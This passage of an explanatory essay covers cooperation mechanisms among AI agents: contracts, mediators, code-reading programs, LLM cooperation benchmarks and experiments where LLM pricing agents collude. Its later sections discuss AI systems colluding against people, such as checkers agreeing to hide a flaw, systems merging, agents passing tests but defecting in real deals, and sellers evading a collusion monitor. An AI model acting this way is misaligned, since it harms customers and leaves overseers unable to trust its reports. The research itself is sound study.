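So having many agents didn't make the gap unavoidable. Paliskara and colleagues note, however, that groups that form on their own may not have a leader. Their experiment also didn't test whether agents learn to cooperate over a long relationship. Claude models judged whether agents had permission to interfere, and their judgments weren't compared with human ones.

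A shared agent does better in the comparison partly because the scores mostly measure total benefit. In the budget example, Anna gets nothing even when the shared agent works as intended. If it instead favoured Anna, perhaps because she paid its operator more, the total would fall from 80 to 30, and Ben and Carla would have no agent of their own to object. They could at least move to another provider if one existed. A dominant system could coordinate everyone's plans in the same way, but its users could not force it to weigh their interests equally.

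## Contracts, mediators and programs that can read each other

Agents that act for different users can't always share a single representative, but they can change the terms on which they deal with each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes how changing the payoffs from outside, or making a conditional promise binding, can make cooperation possible in a one-shot game. Contracts change the payoffs, while mediators and programs that read each other's code make conditional promises binding. None of these devices requires the agents to meet again or to care about each other.

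### A contract that makes a lone defector pay

Suppose A and B are about to swap computing time once. They sign a contract under which, if only one of them defects, it must pay the other 1.5. The defector then gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A now gets 0.5 more by cooperating. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better choice in both columns. A doesn't have to trust B, because the payment goes to the victim. The worst A can get by cooperating is 1.5, more than the 1 it would get if both defected.

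This assumes that the victim collects the payment. As with a court's penalty, the payment times the chance of collecting it must be greater than 1, so a payment of 1.5 works only if victims collect more than two-thirds of the time. A larger payment can make up for less reliable collection, but it also increases the reward for false accusations. If both sides cooperated but A convinces the enforcer that B defected, a payment of 4 raises A's total from 2 to 6.

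### A mediator that acts for both sides

A mediator is a third party that chooses for anyone who delegates to it. Suppose it announces in advance that it will cooperate for A and B if both delegate, but defect for a party that delegates alone. The table shows what A gets.

| | A cooperates | A defects | A delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B cooperates** | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **B defects** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
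| **B delegates** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better by 1 if B delegates too. Nobody has to detect a breach or collect a payment afterwards. But A and B must hand over control of their computing time, because if A can take its block back after the mediator has agreed to the swap, A again has an incentive to defect.

Neither a mediator nor a contract rules out joint defection. If B defects without delegating, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so A has no reason to delegate. Likewise, A gains nothing by signing a contract that B refuses to sign.

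### How well language models use these devices

*CoopEval* compared contracts and mediators with repeated interaction and reputation in the same games. Its six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, which counted as two. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

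They used four main games. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. In a public goods game, three players could pay into a fund that grew by half and was then split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from $2 to $5, and each did best by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, an investor chose whether to entrust more money to a partner, who chose at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

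Under repetition, agents kept the same partner, saw the last three rounds, and played with a discount factor of 0.8. Under reputation, they changed partners every round. In one design they saw their new partner's recent record, and in the other they also saw the records of that partner's former partners. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the group voted on the proposals. The winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

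In theory, all four mechanisms can produce full cooperation. Suppose the original game has an equilibrium, such as joint defection, and another outcome that every player prefers. *CoopEval* proves that the modified game then has an equilibrium with the payoffs of the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, this requires the players to be patient enough. The equilibrium is also "subgame perfect", which means that players would want to carry out their threats if someone cheated. For the simpler reputation design, and for records that go back only a few rounds, *CoopEval* proves a weaker version without subgame perfection.

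In practice, average payoffs differed a great deal between mechanisms. The table shows these payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
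| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts did best on average, but mainly because of their results in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. They only slightly outperformed repetition in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. Without any mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games.

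Cooperation fell from 0.587 under repetition to at most 0.321 under reputation, where partners varied. The longer chain of records made the results worse, although it should have helped agents tell cheats from agents that had punished a cheat. Agents also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. This suggests they were using the records badly, since a good record should count in a partner's favour.

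*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, by *CoopEval*'s lead author Emanuel Tewolde, suggests that contracts and mediators may be easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator gives the agent a simple choice of whether to delegate. The group also needs only one good proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did.

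A contract can move money from one player to another, so an agent can lose by accepting one even if the group as a whole gains. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs.

### What happens when better-earning models spread

Users may switch to agents that earn more. To simulate this, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and let the more successful ones spread over 1,000 steps.

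| | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o and with it most of the remaining cooperation. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed the agents that used the mechanism badly, and the survivors cooperated almost completely. The researchers couldn't test selection under reputation because agents in that setting didn't play in fixed pairings.

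The large differences in the first column may therefore matter less in a market where users can compare results and switch. But selection was limited to six existing models, none of which had been designed to find loopholes in the contracts. A dishonest operator might design an agent to do that.

Tewolde also cautions that *CoopEval* tested particular designs, not whole families of mechanisms. The contracts may have worked well because of the voting procedure, and reputation might have done better if the agents had agreed on how to interpret a record. The researchers ran each pairing only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one pairing. Because the experiment's software made every payment and carried out every mediator's plan, *CoopEval* tested whether agents can use an enforceable contract without testing whether anyone could enforce it.

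### Programs that cooperate only with cooperators

Two agents could cooperate without a mediator if each submitted a program that reads the other's program before it acts. A's program has to make its cooperation conditional on B's, because if it always cooperated, B would read it, defect and get 3.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs that neither player would gain by replacing. The simplest example that produces cooperation is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If B submits anything else, A's CliqueBot defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch.

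CliqueBot is fragile because even a difference that doesn't affect what the program does, such as an added comment, makes both sides defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate and cooperates if and only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

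Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is less obvious, because joint defection seems just as consistent as joint cooperation, since each one's move depends on the other's.

Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of X, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. The proof system can verify this from the two programs' code, so it can prove that if X is provable, X is true. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. There is therefore a proof of X, and both FairBots cooperate.

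The proof of Löb's theorem is short. It uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then X is true." Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and together these give it a proof of X. By assumption, X is true whenever it is provable, so X is true. So if L is provable, then X is true, which is L itself. The system can therefore prove L, and from it X.

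FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Why small differences in design matter

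A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Two FairBots with this kind of limit cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists how high it must be as an open problem.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows a counterintuitive result for a program more trusting than FairBot, one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two such programs both defect when their proof-search limit is high enough. The reasoning is the same as for FairBot, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". If there is a proof that both defect, both will find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

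*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when FairBot meets the trusting program and both have the same limit. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0. An agent that reads code well could still get nothing if its default is too generous.

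Programs can also simulate each other instead of looking for proofs. To prevent an endless chain of A simulating B simulating A, each program cooperates without simulating with a small probability, say 10 percent, and otherwise copies its opponent's simulated move. The chain ends after about ten steps on average. Against such a program, one that always defects gets 3 in 10 percent of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, compared with 2 for cooperating. Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust than proofs.

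### Opacity and hidden changes

These results assume that each side can read the program that will make the decision. In a language model, that program is a neural network with billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that greater intelligence alone would solve this, since human researchers, with billions of neurons each, had largely failed to explain the behavior of a worm with 302 neurons.

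One way around the problem is for the model to write a short, readable program that acts on its behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such programs. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88 percent of the strategies, and for 84 percent after they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

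Suppose A is bound to cooperate when it predicts that B will and to defect otherwise, and its predictions are right with probability r. B gets an average of 2r by cooperating and 3 − 2r by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good if r is 75 percent or more. An accuracy of 88 percent would be enough if B couldn't influence which programs A misreads. But B chooses its own program, and could look for one that A predicts will cooperate but that actually defects.

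Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, revising them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Only agents instructed to deceive often wrote programs designed mainly to mislead, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. When the researchers simulated selection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. Most programs also stopped reading the opponent's code during play and instead reacted to its past moves, which they could have done without access to the code.

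Even a program that both agents fully understand may not determine the outcome. Suppose A shows B a program that will release A's computing time to B at midnight, but A has already scheduled a separate job to take the time back a minute later. B has read the program correctly and still gets almost nothing. Leskelä points out that an agent could make hidden changes like this before an inspection begins, and that searching the agent's whole environment for them would take a lot of resources.

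Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency has no benefit if each side can always change what its program does without changing what the other sees. The possible equilibrium outcomes are then the same as in the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both sides defect. Testing a program on sample cases has the same weakness if the program can distinguish a test from a real deal, because it can cooperate in every test and defect in the real deal.

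Partial information about an opponent's program can be enough for cooperation if it is hard to fake. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs that received imperfect signals about which program they were facing. The programs cooperated only if they were sufficiently confident about their opponent. When they required 80 percent confidence, they always defected in equilibrium if the signals removed 47 percent of the uncertainty, but full cooperation became possible at 48 percent. When they required only 50 percent confidence, removing 14 percent of the uncertainty was enough. Other programs might have different thresholds, but the simulation suggests that a small improvement in transparency could make a large difference.

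### When only one side can read the other

A more capable agent, A, may be able to read a weaker one, B, without being readable itself. Suppose A can see exactly what B will do, but B can't tell whether A will cooperate. A can then defect without changing B's response, so it does. B foresees this and defects too. Being transparent helps B only if B can also see whether A will cooperate. People dealing with a more capable AI system would usually be in B's position.

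Leskelä considers several ways for agents to make credible promises when they can't read each other directly. An agent might trust a second one because they share components, while the second trusts a third because of their shared history. The first and third could then make a deal through the second. Or an agent could send a delegate that it has trained openly for a single negotiation. But the sender would still have to carry out the deal, and the other side might not be able to trust it to.

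Simple automatic devices are easier to understand, but they suit threats better than trade because they can't represent the details of a complicated contract. During the Cold War, for example, the Soviet Union apparently built systems that could trigger nuclear retaliation with little human involvement. More sophisticated promises usually require the other side to spend time and computing power checking them. Leskelä suggests that this favours cooperation over extortion, because the target of a threat has little reason to help verify that the threat is real.

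### Who enforces the contract

If agents can't verify each other's promises, they need someone to hold the money, carry out the mediator's plan or punish a breach. Among agents of similar strength, this has to be a body they all trust, and it can cheat too.

Suppose an escrow service holds a deposit of 1.5 from each of two traders and pays the victim if one of them defects. The service could steal both deposits and gain 3. If it charges each pair a fee of f per round and would lose all its later fees by stealing, it stays honest as long as fδ / (1 − δ) is at least 3. At δ = 0.9, a fee of one third per pair is enough, and the traders can afford it because they gain 2 between them by cooperating. At δ = 0.5, the fee would have to be 3, which is more than they gain. Such a service can therefore help traders who will never meet again, but only if it expects to stay in business.

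Leskelä suggests that AI systems of similar ability might jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them. It would check whether promises were sincere, and the systems would watch one another so that none could secretly bias it. They would have to keep putting resources into it as they grew, since it would need to stay well ahead of them. The arrangement makes sense only while the deals it enables are worth more than its upkeep.

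An arbitrator that only checks whether promises were kept can't collect a penalty from a party that refuses. An enforcer that can do so needs power of its own, and too much power would make it the dominant system. Among four parties of strength 2, an enforcer of strength 5 could defeat any two but not three, like the leader in the earlier example. An enforcer of strength 9 could defeat all four, so they couldn't force it to apply the rules fairly. The weaker enforcer is safer, but it can't punish three parties that cheat together, and it stays under control only if three parties would unite against it.

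A dominant system can enforce contracts between everyone else. It may have reason to, since people who can rely on each other's promises produce more for it to tax or buy. But if the system signs the contract that makes a lone defector pay 1.5, nobody can make it pay, so it still gets 3 by defecting alone and 2 by cooperating.

A mediator has the same problem, because the system could take back whatever it had delegated. So does a program the system publishes, because the system could override the result. People under a dominant system might therefore have very reliable contracts with one another but no way to enforce a contract with the system.

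## When AI systems cooperate at the expense of outsiders

Contracts, reputations and long relationships help agents keep agreements of any kind. Two suppliers can use them to guarantee on-time delivery, or to make sure neither undercuts the other's prices. An agreement not to undercut is a form of collusion, which means cooperation that harms outsiders.

A court will enforce a delivery contract but not a price-fixing agreement. Patience, retaliation and self-executing programs support both kinds of agreement equally well. Tewolde therefore warns against treating more cooperation as inherently safer, and is studying whether mechanisms like those in *CoopEval* can support useful agreements without also helping agents collude.

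### How collusion removes the exit

Much of the case for having many AI systems is that people can leave one that treats them badly. In the earlier example, each system took only 40 percent of its people's output because it risked losing them to a rival. Each system got 5 per round and its people kept 7.5. If two such systems agree to take 60 percent each, moving no longer helps. Each system then gets 6 and its people keep 4, the same as under a single dominant system. The people lose 3.5 while the system gains only 1, because the people also produce less.

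Each system can gain in the short run by breaking the agreement. Suppose that two systems have the same number of people and each gets 6 per round under the agreement. If one takes slightly less than 60 percent, it attracts everyone from its rival and gets almost 12 for a round. If both then return to 40 percent, it gets 5 in each later round. The agreement holds if δ is at least (12 − 6) / (12 − 5), or about 0.86. With five systems, the cheater would get almost 30 for a round, and the threshold would rise to 0.96.

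Adding systems therefore protects outsiders for the same reason that it makes joint restraint harder. But very patient systems could keep even the five-member agreement. Unlike a dominant system, they could still stop cooperating later, which would let people leave again.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

The best evidence on collusion comes from pricing, because experimenters can calculate what competing sellers would charge. The competitive price is the equilibrium of the one-shot game, and the monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit.

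Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied sellers that used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns by trial and error which price works best in each situation. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the researchers changed the number of sellers, their costs or the demand.

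Q-learning programs need a great deal of training. Keppo and colleagues trained theirs until the prices the programs rated best had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Few firms could afford to experiment on their customers for that long, but language models need no such training.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 sellers in a similar market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or say that the rival was also a program. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds and wrote notes to itself. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

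The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. In the first, they repeated that profit was the goal, and in the second, they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and the sellers' joint profits came close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the researchers tested the first prompt again with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average.

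The agents' high prices resulted partly from plans that mentioned avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues rewound the GPT-4 runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. The agent set a substantially higher price. In the original runs, agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several rounds, as they would if they were following a punishment strategy.

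The wording of a prompt can also have unexpected effects. Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, which should have lowered prices because impatient sellers have less reason to collude. But the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. A more explicit instruction worked with Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek sellers, which charged the competitive price when told to give future profits no weight.

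### Markets that mix different models

In most of these experiments, every seller used the same program. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether high prices survive when sellers use different programs. The study used the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Each market had four sellers, which could see the last 20 rounds but couldn't communicate. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

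With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows profit on a scale from 0 percent, what competing sellers would earn, to 100 percent, what a monopolist would earn. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
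| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

Sellers can earn low profits even when prices are high. The four GPT sellers' prices mostly drifted above even the monopoly price, where they lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have under competitive pricing.

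Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Profits averaged 40 percent in the same-model markets and 31 percent in the mixed ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The market with one of each model looks much better for customers, with profits of 2 percent, but it included GPT, which kept every market it joined from settling reliably. Excluding markets with GPT, profits averaged 66 percent in the mixed pairs and 58 percent in the same-model markets. Lee didn't test Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek together without GPT, so GPT's erratic behavior may explain the low profits just as well as diversity does.

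Lee attributes the high prices partly to the models' opening prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, and then both models mostly stopped reacting. When a rival newly undercut them after that point, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22 percent of the time and Claude only 18 percent. DeepSeek benefited from this. In its markets with Gemini, it charged 1.79 on average to Gemini's 1.85 and earned considerably more. The seller that kept the price up was therefore not the one that profited most, which makes it harder to decide whom to hold responsible.

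These agents punished too rarely for the theory of repeated games to explain their behavior fully. If all four charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per round. One that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 that round, then 0.08 per round if the others respond by competing. A seller that expects this response would hold its price if its discount factor δ is at least 0.54. If the others don't respond, it earns more by undercutting them, whatever its δ. High prices that persist through inertia could therefore collapse once one operator deliberately undercuts the others.

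### Which differences between sellers matter

In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, differences in goals and information weakened collusion more than a difference in size. Two patient copies of the same DeepSeek model charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. That markup fell to 10 percent when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. When a language model competed with a Q-learning program, prices never settled. But two DeepSeek models of different sizes still charged 21 percent more than the competitive price, and the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's price.

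Adding sellers may help customers less than the same study suggests. Keppo and colleagues compared prices in all their markets with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee gives a competitive price of 1.33 for the same kind of market with four sellers. By that measure, the four sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study charged about 23 percent too much, rather than 11 percent. With five sellers, the competitive price would be about 1.31, so they charged about 16 percent too much, rather than 3 percent.

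*Institutional AI* (2026) also found no benefit from pairing models from different companies. Two sellers chose how much of two goods to produce, and could collude by dividing the goods between them, one each. On a scale from 0 (no sign of such a division) to 4 (severe), scores averaged 2.98 for three pairs of identical models and 3.22 for three pairs of models from different companies.

The researchers then tried to stop the sellers from dividing the market. Banning it in the prompt barely lowered the average score across all six pairs, from 3.10 to 3.02. An automated monitor that issued warnings and fined sellers 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit lowered the average to 1.82 and cut the share of severe cases from 50 to 6 percent. But the monitor looked for some of the same patterns that determined the score, so the drop may partly reflect sellers learning to avoid those patterns.

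Evidence on written bans on collusion is inconsistent even for a single model. In Keppo and colleagues' market, an instruction to avoid collusion moved the prices of two GPT-5 Mini sellers from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it. In *Institutional AI*, two GPT-5 Mini sellers divided the market more after the ban, and their score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. An operator that profits from high prices also has little reason to add a ban.

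Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee cites a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

### Whether powerful systems would collude against people

A group of powerful AI systems could collude over much more than prices. For example, systems assigned to check one another's work could agree to hide a flaw. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can make such collusion fragile by using diverse systems, giving them separate tasks and rewarding those that expose others.

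Suppose ten systems would gain 10 each by hiding a flaw in a plan, and people offer a reward of 15 to the first system that reveals it. Each system does better by revealing the flaw. Even if the reward works badly and each system has only a 20 percent chance of coming forward, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent.

This calculation assumes that the systems decide independently and that people can check the report. If people can't check it, a system could collect the reward by inventing flaws. The reward also has to exceed any counteroffer. The ten systems gain 100 between them, so they could offer a potential informer 20 to stay silent. Whether it accepts depends on whether it trusts the other systems' promise more than the people's.

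Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early form of digital money, thinks AI systems may be able to make such deals with little effort. They might even merge. Suppose two systems with different goals each control 50 units of resources, and each would waste 10 competing with the other. They could instead build a joint successor that pursues both goals, and give it all their resources. Each goal then gets 50 units instead of 40. Merging also prevents the side that is gaining power from later breaking its word, because the two sides no longer exist separately.

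Dai suggests that the successor could maximise a weighted average of the two goals, but a slight difference in the weights could leave one goal entirely unfulfilled. If one system's goal is to make paperclips, the other's is to make staples, and a unit of resources makes one of either, a successor that gives paperclips a weight of 0.51 and staples 0.49 would make only paperclips. To avoid this, the systems would have to agree on a fixed split or have goals with diminishing returns. They would also need to know each other's real goals, and Dai accepts that they would probably have to look inside each other to learn them.

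One objection is that a neural network's goals may be too entangled with the rest of the network to separate. Dai replies that some AI systems might have separable goals and be nearly as intelligent. Those systems could merge, coordinate better and outcompete the others. This reply assumes that somebody builds such systems and that their advantage in coordination outweighs any loss in intelligence.

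A related argument, from an online discussion of Dai's view, is that AI systems could exclude people without making peace among themselves. European powers fought one another constantly but divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. A Native American leader who relied on treaties and the European balance of power for safety would have been badly mistaken. Likewise, AI systems with different designs, owners and goals might compete fiercely and still leave people out of any deal they reach.

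The colonial analogy is a good reason to doubt that a balance of power among the strong protects the weak. It is less informative about AI systems that act for people, because no European power was meant to represent the colonised. Part of the disagreement between the two sides is over how far AI systems would represent people.

Drexler's proposal works only if AI systems have trouble verifying each other's promises while people can still verify an informer's evidence. Dai's argument assumes that the systems can verify each other's promises but people can't verify the evidence, at least once the systems are more capable than people. Drexler thinks diversity keeps the systems from acting as one, whereas Dai thinks even systems with very different goals can share what they gain by cooperating. The pricing experiments can't settle these disagreements, because their sellers could neither make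 promises nor inspect each other, but they do show that some collusion doesn't require promises.

### When agents choose alike

Drexler's ten systems are much less useful if they are copies that always make the same choice, because the chance that all of them stay silent is then 80 percent instead of 11 percent.

Similarity can also make a crowded market behave like one with few sellers. Suppose that 20 sellers share a profit of 100 equally, so each earns 5 per round. If they decide independently, the agreement holds only if δ is at least 0.95. Now suppose that half of them use one model and half another, and that copies always act alike. A seller that undercuts does so together with nine others, so it gets only 10 instead of 100. The threshold falls to (10 − 5) / 10, or 0.5, the same as for two sellers. If all 20 use one model, none can gain by undercutting, because the others would cut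 their prices too.

The same reasoning can produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A thinks that if it switches from defecting to cooperating, B will switch too with probability b and will otherwise still defect. A then expects a payoff of 2b from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if b is above 1/2. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. According to causal decision theory, A should defect because its choice has no effect on B's. According to evidential decision theory, A should treat its own choice as evidence of what B will do.

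Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar their partner was, from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten decisions from each model at each level. Six of the models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, with most of the change occurring by 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent, in seven decisions out of ten, and less at higher scores. The older GPT-4o chose largely at random.

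The researchers then told five of the models where the score came from. Scores from a test of moral reasoning and from a personality questionnaire had similar effects. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when a high score came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored the random scores, but a score of 100 percent still had some effect on both. Kundu and colleagues point out that people may make a similar mistake, since they tend to be more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

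The models also overestimated how similar they were. Their answers to very hard exam questions differed so much that they almost always defected when similarity scores were based on actual agreement, with an average payoff of 1.02. When the models judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, the average payoff rose to 1.62.

A dishonest agent could exploit this by faking a high score and then defecting. But outsiders may be in greater danger when the agents are right to trust one another. Sellers that expect their rivals to think as they do might keep prices high without promising anything or threatening to retaliate. Lee notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement, which would be hard to find in such a case.

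But using the same model doesn't guarantee collusion. Lee's four GPT sellers never settled on a price, and half of the runs with four DeepSeek sellers ended close to the competitive level. Kundu and colleagues found that similarity produced much less cooperation in a game with more than two players, and they didn't test its effect in a market. In practice, copies may act for different firms, with different instructions and sales records, which could lead them to make different choices.
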